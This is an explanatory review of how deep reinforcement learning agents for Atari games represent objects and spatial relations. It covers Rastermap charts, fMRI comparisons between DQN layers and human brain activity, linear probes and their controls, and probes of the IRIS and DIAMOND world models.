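Rastermap, a method by Stringer and colleagues, provides a later check that does not use t-SNE. It was developed for recordings of animal brains and, unlike the state maps, sorts units rather than states. The program groups the units into about 100 clusters by their activity over time. For each pair of clusters, it finds the highest correlation between the activity of one and the slightly later activity of the other. It then arranges the clusters in a line so that similar ones are neighbours and those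 active earlier tend to come first. The resulting chart has units on one axis and time on the other.

The team applied this analysis to DQN agents for Pong, Space Invaders, Enduro and Seaquest, using the activity of units in all layers during one playthrough of each game. In Pong, the same sequence of activity recurred with every rally, and different units were active when the ball moved right and when it moved left. The details of each rally appeared only as finer differences in the activity. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, groups of units were also active together in sequence, but the sequences were less orderly.

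Enduro is a racing game in which day turns to night and the weather changes to fog or ice. The chart mainly reflected these changes. Mostly separate groups of units were active in each condition, even though the task of overtaking cars stays the same. Stringer and colleagues found that a small set of units, mainly in the higher layers, was active in more than one condition.

This fits the idea that higher layers drop some visual detail, but most units at every depth could still depend on the weather. The overall picture also depends mostly on the lower layers, because they have far more units. In a network of the standard size, the first convolutional layer has 12,800 of the 21,632 hidden units and the last hidden layer has 512. The team regards Rastermap as a way to find patterns that then need a quantitative test, and they reported no such test for the Atari agents.

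### Predicting brain activity from a DQN

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (2021), Cross, Cockburn and colleagues compared DQN's layers with the human brain. Six people played Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders for an hour and a half each inside a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. The scanner measured these changes in small cubes of the brain called voxels, each 2.5 millimetres wide.

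The team trained a separate DQN for each game, without any human data, and then fed it the screens the participants had seen. They reduced each of the four hidden layers to 100 numbers per moment and averaged these over each second. Because the blood response lags behind neural activity, they shifted the numbers by five and six seconds. For every voxel, they fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the recorded signal and tested the prediction on held-out parts of the recording.

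The predictions worked best along the dorsal visual stream, a pathway that runs from the visual cortex at the back of the head to the posterior parietal cortex and helps guide movement. They also worked in motor and premotor areas, which control and prepare movements. They were worse in the ventral stream, which is more involved in recognising objects.

A good prediction might just mean that both the brain and the network respond to movement on the screen. The team therefore tried four alternatives in place of the DQN's layers:

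| Alternative | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Presses of the left and right hand | Whether hand movements explain the match |
| 100 principal components of the pixels | Whether simple visual features do |
| A DQN trained on one of the other games | Whether any trained DQN would do |
| A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the screens | Whether learning about the images is enough, without rewards or actions |

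DQN beat all four alternatives in every game, except in one participant. None of the four was an untrained network. However, a later study by another group, described below, found that the architecture alone was not enough to predict brain activity, so training on the game seems to matter.

### Depth and object positions

Cross and colleagues found that all the brain regions, even the early visual cortex, best matched DQN's last convolutional layer and its fully connected layer. There was no clear progression from early visual areas matching the network's early layers to parietal and motor areas matching its later ones. The team suggests that the output of DQN's first layers is still too close to raw pixels to match the cortex, which receives an image that the eye and other structures have already compressed a good deal.

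They supported this with a comparison that doesn't involve the brain. For many pairs of Pong screens, they computed how different the two screens are in a given layer and how different they are in six variables: the heights of the two paddles and the ball's position and velocity, each in two directions. The rank correlation between the two lists of differences is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order.

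The correlation with the six variables was only 0.058 for the raw pixels, but 0.53 for the last convolutional layer and 0.55 for the fully connected layer. The first layer was still almost a copy of the pixels, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. So Pong screens with similar object positions are similar in the deeper layers even though their pixels aren't especially similar. This is much firmer evidence than the clusters on a t-SNE map, because it is a number that can be compared with a baseline, the raw pixels.

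The small difference between 0.53 and 0.55 is as interesting for the common account as the large rise from the pixels. By this measure, the fully connected layer adds almost nothing to what the last convolutional layer has done. However, the six variables describe each object separately. If the ball and the agent's paddle both move up by 30 pixels, the offset between them stays the same, but the new screen is very different from the old one as measured by the six variables. A layer that encoded only offsets would represent both screens identically. A comparison based on offsets could show whether the fully connected layer shifts toward encoding them, but the team did not report one.

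They also used the DQN's layers to predict whether a participant would move left or right (up or down in Pong). The predictions were correct 84.3 percent of the time in Enduro, 75.0 percent in Pong and 67.9 percent in Space Invaders, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The last two hidden layers contributed most in Enduro and Space Invaders, but the first two contributed more in Pong, contrary to the common account. However, the sizes of the weights in such a model only roughly indicate how much each layer contributes, because neighbouring layers carry much of the same information.

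### Weather, invaders and the parietal cortex

The weather in Enduro and the number of invaders left in Space Invaders change the screen a lot but have little to do with whether a player moves left or right. The team checked this with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one variable reveals nothing about the other. Weather had zero mutual information with the participants' moves and 1.70 with the main component of the pixels, where 1.81 would be a perfect match. The number of invaders had 0.07 with the moves and 1.52 with the main pixel component.

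Cross and colleagues then looked at each of the 64 filters in the last convolutional layer. They measured how much information the filter carried about the irrelevant variable, either the weather or the number of invaders, and how well it predicted activity in each brain region. The posterior parietal cortex matched the filters that were less sensitive to the irrelevant variable, while early visual areas matched those filters least. In Enduro, one of the filters that best predicted brain activity responded to cars and the sides of the road, and one of the worst responded to the score.

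This result compares filters within a single layer, so it doesn't show that DQN discards the weather as depth increases. In Enduro all four layers were very similar to one another, which agrees with the dominance of weather in the Rastermap chart. The team says that most filters still carried information about the irrelevant variables, and that DQN plays badly when, for example, the contrast of the screen changes. The number of invaders, though irrelevant to the choice between left and right, could still matter for estimating future score, since there are fewer points to win when few invaders remain.

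### A network with memory

A group in Dresden has since repeated this kind of comparison with more people and newer networks (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2025, *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior*). They recorded the key presses of 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro, and predicted these from the outputs of three networks: a basic DQN, Ape-X, and SEED, a newer agent with a memory component (an LSTM) that carries information over from earlier frames. SEED's outputs predicted the presses best in all three games. In Enduro, the correlation between predicted and actual presses was 0.48 for SEED, 0.35 for Ape-X and 0.30 for the basic DQN.

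In *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026) scanned 23 people playing the same three games and used the hidden layers of the three networks to predict the recordings. All three networks predicted activity along the dorsal stream, as in the earlier study. SEED again made the best predictions, and most of its advantage came from the layer after the LSTM. The three networks' convolutional layers predicted brain activity about equally well.

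The team then assigned each voxel to the SEED layer that predicted it best. Voxels in the early visual cortex were more likely to match the convolutional layers. Those in the posterior parietal, premotor and lateral prefrontal cortex were more likely to match the LSTM and the layer after it. Cross and colleagues had looked for this progression but had not found it. Haberland and colleagues suggest that the memory component may explain the difference, since earlier studies of DQNs without one found no progression, while a network with memory that learned to imitate human players showed it.

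That is a reasonable guess, but SEED also differs from the basic DQN in other ways. It has more units, receives the reward as an input, and was trained on about 40 billion frames, compared with the DQN's 60 million. The team acknowledges that SEED's size and training could explain part of the result. The progression is also coarse. Within the visual cortex, SEED's three convolutional layers showed no order. The primary motor cortex, which sends out commands for movement, matched the early layers more than the premotor cortex did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the network's layers ran neatly from seeing to acting.

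The result is also limited as evidence about the common account, because the standard Atari network has no memory and only one hidden layer above the convolutions. The finding about SEED's upper layers may come from information about the past, which the standard network gets only from its four stacked frames.

### Relations, scores or actions

Taken at face value, the maps and the brain studies suggest that the deeper layers group game states more by what matters for play than a comparison of raw pixels would, and that some of their units drop irrelevant visual detail. A layer that encodes spatial relations would do this, but so would one that encodes only how many points the agent expects or only the agent's next action.

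Comparing some pairs of Pong screens would distinguish these possibilities. The table shows whether each kind of layer would place the screens in each pair close together or far apart.

| Two Pong screens | Encodes the vertical offset | Encodes the coming action | Encodes the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball 10 pixels above the paddle, or 40 above, with time to reach it in both | Apart | Together | Together |
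| Ball 40 pixels above the paddle and still far away, or 40 above and about to pass it | Together | Together | Apart |
| Ball 40 pixels above the paddle, or 40 below, with time to reach it in both | Apart | Apart | Together |

The outputs of a DQN are weighted sums of its last hidden layer, so that layer has to contain enough information for both the expected score and the action. It is not yet known whether the layer also encodes the offset. Only the pair in the first row tests this in isolation, and none of these studies reports such a comparison.

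There is some evidence that the layer represents more than the expected score. In Seaquest, the map separated states with a diver on board, although the diver did not raise the estimated score. In Pac-Man, states with a visible bonus box formed their own cluster, although the agent gave them a low value. The box is worth 100 points, but training clipped this to 1. However, neither feature is a spatial relation, since the first is an item in the display and the second is the presence of a single object.

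Brain recordings can't show whether a layer computes the offset between two heights or encodes only the heights themselves. The researchers fit a weighted sum of the layer's features to each voxel, and a weighted sum can recover the offset from two separate heights, just as a linear probe can. A voxel that follows the offset would therefore match a layer that encodes only the heights. The match would show that the layer and the voxel share information, but not which of them had computed the offset.

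Knowing what a brain region does doesn't help either, because neuroscientists have linked the posterior parietal cortex to the positions of objects, the preparation of movements and decisions, which are roughly the alternatives we need to tell apart. Haberland and colleagues warn that accurate prediction doesn't mean that a network works as the brain does. To find out whether a layer encodes the offset, researchers have to specify the offset in advance and try to read it out with a probe.

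## Reading object positions out of the network with probes

Most published probes of Atari networks test for the positions of single objects, and most of those networks never learned to play. Spatial relations are harder to test this way because a linear probe can compute some of them itself.

### How to score a linear probe

A linear probe predicts a quantity y with a weighted sum of a layer's activations, ŷ = w·h + b. The experimenter chooses w and b to make the average squared error as small as possible on one set of frames, and then scores the probe on new ones. The usual score is

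R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of y).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0. If the ball's vertical position has a standard deviation of 20 pixels and the probe is typically off by 10 pixels, R² is 1 − 100/400 = 0.75, which is fairly high even though 10 pixels is more than half the height of a Pong paddle.

A probe can also treat each possible value of y as a separate label. It then computes one weighted sum per value and picks the value with the highest sum. The usual score is F1 = 2pr/(p + r), where p is precision and r is recall. For the value 37, precision is the share of the probe's "37" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of true 37s that it correctly identifies. A prediction that is one pixel off counts as fully wrong, so F1 can be low even when the error in pixels is small.

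### A benchmark of 22 games

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) built the main benchmark for such probes in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They read annotated program code for 22 games to find which of the console's 128 bytes of memory hold which variables. This gave them 308 variables whose true values they could read for every frame. Later work often relies on these RAM labels.

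The team compared several encoders, which are networks that turn a screen into a short list of numbers, in this case 256. All of them had a similar convolutional design and took a single full-resolution greyscale frame as input, so they had no direct information about velocity. For each variable, the team trained a linear probe with 256 possible answers on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others. They left out variables that hardly changed.

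This table shows the average F1 scores on frames from a player that moved at random:

| Variables | Commonest value | Untrained | VAE | Pixel-Pred | CPC | ST-DIM | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, such as balls and missiles | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| The player's own position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects, such as enemies | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
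| Score, clock, lives and display | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous, such as which bricks remain | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

None of these encoders learned from rewards. The first column gives the results of guessing without using the screen, and the last gives those of an encoder trained on the RAM labels. The four encoders from VAE to ST-DIM are self-supervised, meaning they learned from the frames alone. The VAE learned to compress and rebuild a frame, and Pixel-Pred learned to predict the next one. CPC and ST-DIM learned to distinguish frames close together in time from frames paired at random. ST-DIM, the team's own method, also did this for small patches of the screen.

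The untrained encoder did surprisingly well on everything except small objects. Its mean score over all games was 0.44, higher than the VAE's 0.40. So when a probe finds an enemy's position in a trained network, much of its success may come from the architecture.

Training helped most when the objective rewarded encoding the variable being probed. The VAE did badly on balls and missiles, probably because they cover only a few pixels, so leaving them out hardly affects how well it reconstructs the frame. In Boxing, the on-screen clock alone is enough to tell which frames belong together. CPC scored 0.79 on the clock but between 0.04 and 0.19 on the boxers' coordinates.

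### The agent trained by reward

In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient method. The probes read the last hidden layer, the 256 values from which the agent computes its action. The mean score was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for the untrained encoder on the same frames and 0.11 for guessing the most common value. The PPO agents scored lower than the untrained encoder in 20 of the 22 games, tied with it in Asteroids and scored much higher in Tennis (0.66 against 0.25).

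In some games, the agent had learned very little. It scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the probe's F1 was 0.07, against 0.68 for the untrained encoder. But in Pong the agent won 21 to 0, and the probe's F1 was still only 0.09, against 0.10 for the untrained encoder. The agent needed some information about the ball's position to return it.

I think the result is most likely poor because playing well doesn't require the layer to encode exact coordinates. Choosing a move requires only the ball's approximate distance above or below the paddle, and F1 counts an approximately correct position as wrong. A last hidden layer that encoded only this offset would also score badly, because the same offset occurs at many heights. The poor result is therefore compatible with the common account's claim about spatial relations, but it is equally compatible with a layer that encodes little beyond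 the next action. The convolutional layers below may well encode the positions, but the team didn't probe them separately and calls its results preliminary.

A network trained by reward can learn to encode positions that a probe can read, if the task requires them. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) tests agents on picture puzzles that they solve by rearranging tiles. Agents tended to learn faster when a probe could read the arrangement from their encoders more accurately. Probing studies of video games have often used self-supervised encoders instead. For example, Trivedi, Makantasis and colleagues (2022) probed such encoders on three 3D games in *Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images*.

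### Where the ball will land

*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) probed the last hidden layer of three DQN agents for Pong. The standard agent had trained against the game's built-in opponent, and the other two had trained against earlier versions of themselves. The "Pool" agent played versions drawn at random from the last five saved, while the "Chainer" agent played its immediate predecessor until it won by an average of more than 15 points.

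The team reasoned that a good player should be able to predict where the ball will reach its side of the board. They trained a linear probe to predict this landing height, which ranges from 0 to 82 pixels, from the layer's 512 activations. They used 10,000 frames for training and 10,000 for testing, all from the last 30 steps before the ball arrived.

| Agent | Mean squared error | Typical error in pixels (square root) | R² |
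|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 276.97 | 16.6 | 0.41 |
| Pool | 211.84 | 14.6 | 0.55 |
| Chainer | 202.41 | 14.2 | 0.57 |

He and colleagues compare these errors with about 1,600 for random guessing, which makes the probes look better than they are. The errors and R² values imply that the landing height has a variance of about 470, so always guessing the average gives a typical error of 21.7 pixels. The probe on the standard agent reduces this to 16.6, which is still about twice the height of a paddle on this scale.

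It is also unclear what the probe reads. For a ball at height y with speed vₓ across and v_y down, and with a horizontal distance D still to go, the landing height before any bounce is

y + D · v_y / vₓ.

The second term contains a product and a quotient, so a weighted sum of position and speed can't produce it in general. But shortly before the ball lands, its current height is already a good estimate of where it will land. So is the height of the agent's paddle, since a good player has usually started moving towards the right place. Either height could account for the R² of 0.41, even if the layer doesn't predict where the ball will land. Probing for the current heights or probing an untrained network would help to settle this, but the team reported neither.

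The comparison between agents is more useful. All three have the same kind of network, but probes can read the landing height, or something correlated with it, more easily from the self-play agents. Longer training doesn't explain this, because the standard agent trained for 45 million steps and Pool for 25 million. However, the study tested only one agent of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

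A forum post by Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, *finding the estimate of the value of a state in rl agents*, describes probes at several depths of a PPO agent in two-player Pong. They were looking for the agent's estimate of how well it was doing. Their probe used no labels. It took each moment of the game from both players' points of view, s and s′, and searched for a direction in the activations whose read-out f made this loss small:

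(f(s) + f(s′))² + α · [(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²].

The first term requires the two read-outs to be opposites, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The rest pushes them towards 1 and −1. In late layers of the network that estimates the expected result, the probe found something like that result. In early layers and in the policy network, it mostly found which side the ball was on or approaching.

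The loss helps explain this. If f is 1 when the ball is on a player's own side and −1 when it isn't, the loss is zero. An accurate estimate of an even game is 0 for both players, which gives a loss of 2α. The loss therefore favors a probe that tracks the ball. Both features describe a single object, one its position and the other its direction of movement. Dumas and colleagues call their work an initial exploration and did not calculate scores for the probes.

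These studies leave largely open what each layer represents in agents trained by reward. Researchers have systematically probed every layer of IRIS and DIAMOND, but these two networks were trained to predict the next screen.

### Offsets come free with positions

The difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum. If w₁·h + b₁ gives the ball's height and w₂·h + b₂ gives the paddle's, then (w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂) gives the vertical offset between them, even if no part of the network compares the two objects.

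Take a layer with only two units. The activation of one is h₁ = 0.1 × ball height. The other mixes the two objects: h₂ = 0.1 × paddle height + 0.05 × ball height. If the ball is at 120 and the paddle at 90, then h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 15. The read-outs are:

- ball: 10h₁ = 120
- paddle: 10h₂ − 5h₁ = 150 − 60 = 90
- offset: 15h₁ − 10h₂ = 180 − 150 = 30

If both objects move down by 40 pixels, to 160 and 130, the offset is still 30, but the activations become 16 and 21. Neither unit tracks the offset, and the probe does all of the subtraction.

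When ordinary least-squares probes are fitted on the same frames, the offset probe's weights exactly equal the ball probe's weights minus the paddle probe's. Training a separate probe for the offset therefore can't reveal a computation that the other two don't, but it does show how their errors combine, which can be useful.

Suppose both heights have a standard deviation of 40 pixels, and a correlation of 0.95 because the agent keeps its paddle near the ball. The offset then has a variance of only 2 × 1,600 × (1 − 0.95) = 160. Compare two possible layers:

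| What the layer encodes | R² for ball height | R² for offset |
|---|---|---|
| Both heights, each with an independent error of 5 pixels | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Only the offset, exactly | 0.03 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the offset's squared error is 25 + 25 = 50, so its score is 1 − 50/160 = 0.69. This is lower than the ball's score only because the offset varies so little in good play. If the two heights were independent, the same layer would score 0.98 on the offset too. The 0.69 is therefore not evidence that the layer represents relations poorly.

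As the second row shows, if the offset is much easier to read than the two heights, the layer has kept the relation and discarded the positions it was computed from. A readable offset alone is weak evidence of this.

### Distance and contact do not

Distance is different because it ignores which object is higher. Put the ball and the paddle each at height 50 or 150:

| | Paddle at 50 | Paddle at 150 |
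|---|---|---|
| Ball at 50 | distance 0, contact possible | distance 100 |
| Ball at 150 | distance 100 | distance 0, contact possible |

If a read-out adds one number that depends only on the ball to another that depends only on the paddle, its values in the two diagonal cells must have the same total as its values in the other two. The distances total 0 in the diagonal cells and 200 in the other two, so no such read-out can give the right distance in all four cells. The same is true of contact, where the totals are 2 and 0 if contact counts as 1. Such a read-out can give the right offset in all four cells, since both totals are 0.

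While the ball is in the opponent's half in Pong, practically no convolutional unit covers both the ball and the agent's paddle. Each activation therefore depends on at most one of them, and any weighted sum of activations is a term that depends on the ball plus a term that depends on the paddle. If the test frames include all four combinations of two ball heights and two paddle heights, a linear probe should be unable to read the vertical distance correctly from the convolutional layers, however well the agent has trained. It might succeed when the ball is closer to the paddle, because some units there cover both objects.

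The fully connected layer could make the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle readable with two units. One would have the activation max(0, ball − paddle) and the other max(0, paddle − ball), where "ball" and "paddle" are the objects' heights, and the sum of the activations is the distance. If the ball is at height 80 and the paddle is at 50, the activations are 30 and 0.

A successful distance probe is therefore better evidence of a computed relation than a successful offset probe, but it doesn't prove that the agent learned the relation. A fully connected layer with random weights also combines information about the two objects and sets negative sums to zero, and a probe on 512 such units might approximate the distance fairly well. The result also depends on how distance is measured. OCAtari's measure adds the horizontal and vertical gaps, and in Pong the ball is nearly always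 to the left of the agent's paddle. The horizontal gap is then an ordinary offset, which a linear probe can read whenever it can read the positions, so the vertical gap should be probed separately.

### Positions in raw pixels

A linear probe may be able to read an object's position directly from the screen's pixels, without a network. Suppose a black screen has one white pixel of brightness 1 in row 37. If the probe multiplies each pixel's brightness by its row number and adds up the results, it gets 37, and if the pixel moves, it gets the new row number. The same method works for an object of several pixels if the sum is divided by the object's total brightness. An unchanging background only adds a constant, which the probe's bias b can cancel.

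Pong is close to this ideal case because its objects mostly stay in separate columns. Suppose the paddle fills rows 30 to 35 in two columns of the reduced image, the ball is a single pixel in row 50 somewhere to the left, and all these pixels have brightness 1. In the paddle's columns, the probe weights each pixel by its row number divided by 12, the number of paddle pixels, and the weighted sum is the paddle's average row, 32.5. In the columns where only the ball moves, the weight is the row number itself, so the sum is 50. Subtracting the paddle weights from the ball weights gives a single probe that computes the vertical offset, 17.5 rows, directly from the pixels.

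This is compatible with the finding of Cross and colleagues that differences in raw pixels between Pong screens hardly correlated with differences in object positions. Their comparison weighted all pixels equally, while a probe can rely on just the few that matter for position.

In Seaquest, sharks, submarines and divers all pass through the same area. If a probe uses row numbers as weights, two sharks in rows 30 and 50 give the same total as two sharks in row 40, and a diver also adds to the total. A filter that responds to only one kind of object would help here, so Seaquest is a better test than Pong of whether convolutional layers make objects easier to read out.

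### Checks for a relation probe

At each layer, a probe needs to predict object positions more accurately than probes trained on the raw pixels and on the same layer of an untrained copy of the network. The untrained copy matters because, as *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) reports, agents whose convolutional layers stay random can still reach expert play in Pong.

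One way to check whether a probe's score reflects what the network represents is to train a second probe on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed this for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In Pong, an experimenter could assign a fixed random label to each ball height and train the second probe to predict it. The difference between the real probe's score and the control's is called selectivity. If selectivity is low, the probe may be flexible enough to learn almost anything.

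Researchers disagree about how to interpret control scores. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects that random labels mainly reward memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control scores fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the scores depend on the layer as well as the probe. The same problem would arise in Atari networks. A ball at a different height activates a different place in a convolutional map, and a linear probe can assign any label to each place, so a high control score there reflects the map more than the probe.

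For relations, shuffled labels are more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control on language models, where a probe might do well just by recognising the position in the text. It shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. In Pong, one could shuffle the offsets among frames with the same ball height. The control probe could then learn only what the ball's height predicts about the offset, so any advantage of the real probe would have to come from other information, such as the paddle's position.

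Objects that move together are also hard to tell apart with a probe. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a 99.6 percent correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, so a probe trained to find the ball may instead be tracking the paddle. Test frames have to break this correlation. *HackAtari* (2024) makes this possible by overwriting the parts of the console's memory that hold an object's position.

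With this kind of control over the screen, an experimenter could also train an offset probe only on frames from the upper half of the court and test it on the lower half. The probe would fail on a layer with separate units for each arrangement of ball and paddle, because it would have no useful weights for arrangements missing from its training data. It would succeed on a layer with a general code for the offset, but also on the two-unit layer above, which encodes the heights separately, so the test could not distinguish between those two layers.

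An experimenter has to examine the activations themselves to tell whether a layer encodes the heights of the ball and paddle separately or encodes the offset between them. Moving both down by 10 pixels leaves the offset unchanged, while moving the ball down by 10 and the paddle up by 10 changes it by 20. If a layer has separate, equally strong codes for the two heights, its activations change by the same amount in both cases. A unit tuned to the offset responds only to the second change, wherever the ball and paddle are on the court. The best action and the expected score should also be the same across the screens, because otherwise the unit may be encoding one of those instead. No one appears to have published this test for an Atari agent trained by reward.

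Even a clean probe result would show only what the layer encodes, not how well the network uses it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduces a network that plans routes through two rooms. A linear probe for position scored above 0.997 out of 1, yet the original method had planned worse than a rival in this environment. The network encoded position, so the weakness apparently lay in how the system predicted or planned with it.

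### Matching units to logical formulas

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from single units instead of a whole layer. For each unit, they search for a logical formula that is true exactly when the unit is active. They tested the method on DQN agents for Blackjack and for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. Neither agent received screen images. The LunarLander agent received eight numbers, including position, speed and whether each leg touches the ground.

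The method divides each continuous input into four bands, with the boundaries where the agent's estimate of future score changes most. It then combines conditions such as "high altitude" with "and", "or" and "not". The match between a unit and a formula is the Jaccard similarity:

(states where the unit is active and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of these holds).

One LunarLander unit matched the formula "left leg and right leg on the ground" with a similarity of 0.984. The agent didn't have to work out this contact from positions, because its inputs already included the two leg sensors. The best match, at 0.999, was a formula with five conditions on rotation, sideways speed, leg contact and altitude. High similarities also need to be compared with the similarity expected by chance. If a unit is active in 90 percent of states and an unrelated formula is true in 90 percent,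 both hold in 81 percent and at least one holds in 99 percent, so their similarity by chance is 81/99, or about 0.82.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the inputs to see whether the agent's behaviour would change. When they moved the lander from the right of the pad to the left, a unit that had matched "on the right" switched off, and the agent stopped firing its left engine. This supports the formula as a description of the unit. But moving the lander affects every unit that depends on its position, so the test doesn't show that this unit caused the change in action.

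Using the method on Atari agents would require object positions from RAM labels. Each of its basic conditions concerns one variable, so spatial relations take many conditions to express. With four bands for each height, "the ball is in a lower band than the paddle" takes at least six, and the search stopped at five. Adding the offset and the distance as variables would solve this. Wide layers may be a bigger obstacle, because the match between units and formulas was worse in wider LunarLander networks. The agents the team analysed had only 64 units per layer, compared with 512 in the last hidden layer of the standard Atari network.

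## Networks trained to predict the next screen: IRIS and DIAMOND

A world model is a network that predicts the next screen from recent screens and actions. An agent with a good world model can practise on predicted screens instead of real ones. IRIS and DIAMOND are Atari agents that learn this way, and a researcher has probed their world models stage by stage for the positions of objects. The probed networks don't choose the agent's moves, so the results are better evidence of how a network represents entities than of how an agent acts.

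### How the agents use a world model

Both agents repeat a cycle of playing the real game and recording it, training the world model on the recordings, and then training a policy network inside the world model. The usual test is Atari 100k, a set of 26 games with a limit of 100,000 actions in the real version of each, equivalent to about two hours of human play.

Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) introduced IRIS in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*. A convolutional encoder turns each 64×64 colour frame into a 4×4 grid of tokens, each from a vocabulary of 512, and a decoder turns the tokens back into an image. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, takes the tokens and actions from up to 20 steps and predicts the next frame's tokens one by one. It also predicts the reward and whether the game ends.

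Sixteen tokens per frame, each with 512 possible values, hold only 144 bits, so the encoding can omit objects. In the game Alien, the decoded frames often lacked the player. With 64 tokens per frame, they showed the player, enemies and rewards correctly.

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) describes DIAMOND, which does not use tokens. Its network learns to remove noise added to the true next frame, given the last four frames and actions. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes it in three steps. The network is a U-Net, in which encoder stages shrink the image to a small map, the bottleneck, and decoder stages enlarge it again. Skip connections copy the output of each encoder stage directly to the decoder stage of the same size.

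DIAMOND scored 132.5 in Breakout and 20.4 in Pong, while IRIS scored 83.7 and 14.6. Alonso and colleagues attribute such gains to visual detail, because the two agents have similar policy networks but the bricks and score digits that IRIS predicts change inconsistently between frames.

| | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next screen | Transformer over image tokens | U-Net that removes noise |
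| Chooses the action | Separate convolutional network with an LSTM | Separate convolutional network with an LSTM |
| Input to the action network in real play | The real screen, encoded into tokens and decoded again | The real screen |

After training, one could delete IRIS's transformer or DIAMOND's U-Net without changing a single move in the real game.

### Ball, paddle and score at each stage

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (March 2026), Zhang froze both world models and recorded their activations on 10,000 frames per game. In Breakout, the probes had to recover the ball's horizontal and vertical positions, the paddle's horizontal position and the score. In Pong, they had to recover the ball's horizontal and vertical positions and the vertical positions of the two paddles. The true values came from RAM labels.

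Zhang fitted two probes for each variable at each stage, a linear one with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression) and a small neural network with two hidden layers. Zhang trained each probe on four fifths of the frames and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been the test set.

Zhang scored the probes with R², which is negative when a probe does worse than always guessing the average. This can happen on new frames if the weights have fitted chance patterns in the training set, but not on the training frames themselves, where the fit can be no worse than setting every weight to zero and outputting the average. For example, if a position has a standard deviation of 20 pixels and the probe's typical error is 30 pixels, R² is 1 − 900/400 = −1.25.

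The table shows the linear results for Breakout, with the best stage of each network:

| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

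The paddle and the score can be read almost perfectly from both networks, but also from the raw pixels, so we learn little about the networks from these results. The ball is a more informative test, but its position is harder to read. Even the best horizontal result, 0.85, leaves a typical error of about 39 percent of the standard deviation, and the vertical error is about 65 percent.

In IRIS, the ball's horizontal position can be decoded about equally well from the image encoder (R² of 0.83) and the ten transformer layers (0.84 to 0.85). R² for the paddle and score stays above 0.99 in every layer. Zhang suggests that the encoder represents where things are and the transformer represents how they change. This is plausible because the encoder receives one frame at a time and can't detect motion, but none of the probed variables was a velocity, so the results don't test the idea directly.

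DIAMOND's results for the same variable change sharply with depth:

| Stage of DIAMOND's U-Net | R² for the ball's horizontal position, Breakout |
|---|---|
| First three encoder stages | Negative, as low as −1.45 |
| Fourth encoder stage | 0.78 |
| Bottleneck | 0.81 |
| Third decoder stage | −0.27 |

The small neural network reached 0.91 at that third decoder stage, higher than any linear probe. So the ball's position is still present after the bottleneck, although the linear probe fails to recover it. Zhang hypothesizes that the skip connections carry the low-level detail past the bottleneck, so only the bottleneck needs an abstract summary of the game.

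Both networks did better in Pong than in Breakout. Linear probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND. DIAMOND's third decoder stage scored 0.95, compared with −0.27 in Breakout. Zhang attributes the difference to Pong's simpler screen, which has fewer objects and no bricks.

### Why the raw pixels fail

Zhang takes the failure of the raw-pixel probe as a sign that the world models extract structure that isn't readable from the screen. But a linear probe can in principle read the position of a small bright object from raw pixels, so the probe more likely failed because it had too few frames to learn the right weights.

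A 64×64 colour frame has 12,288 values, and each probe trained on 8,000 frames. If the baseline used the full colour frame, it had more weights than examples and could fit the training frames almost perfectly without finding a rule that works on new ones. At this resolution the ball covers only a pixel or so and can be in thousands of places, so each place occurs in only a few training frames. The bricks change many more pixels, so the probe can fit many accidental patterns. The paddle is wider and stays in one row, so it has at most 64 positions, each with more than 100 training frames on average. That would explain why the same method predicts its position almost perfectly.

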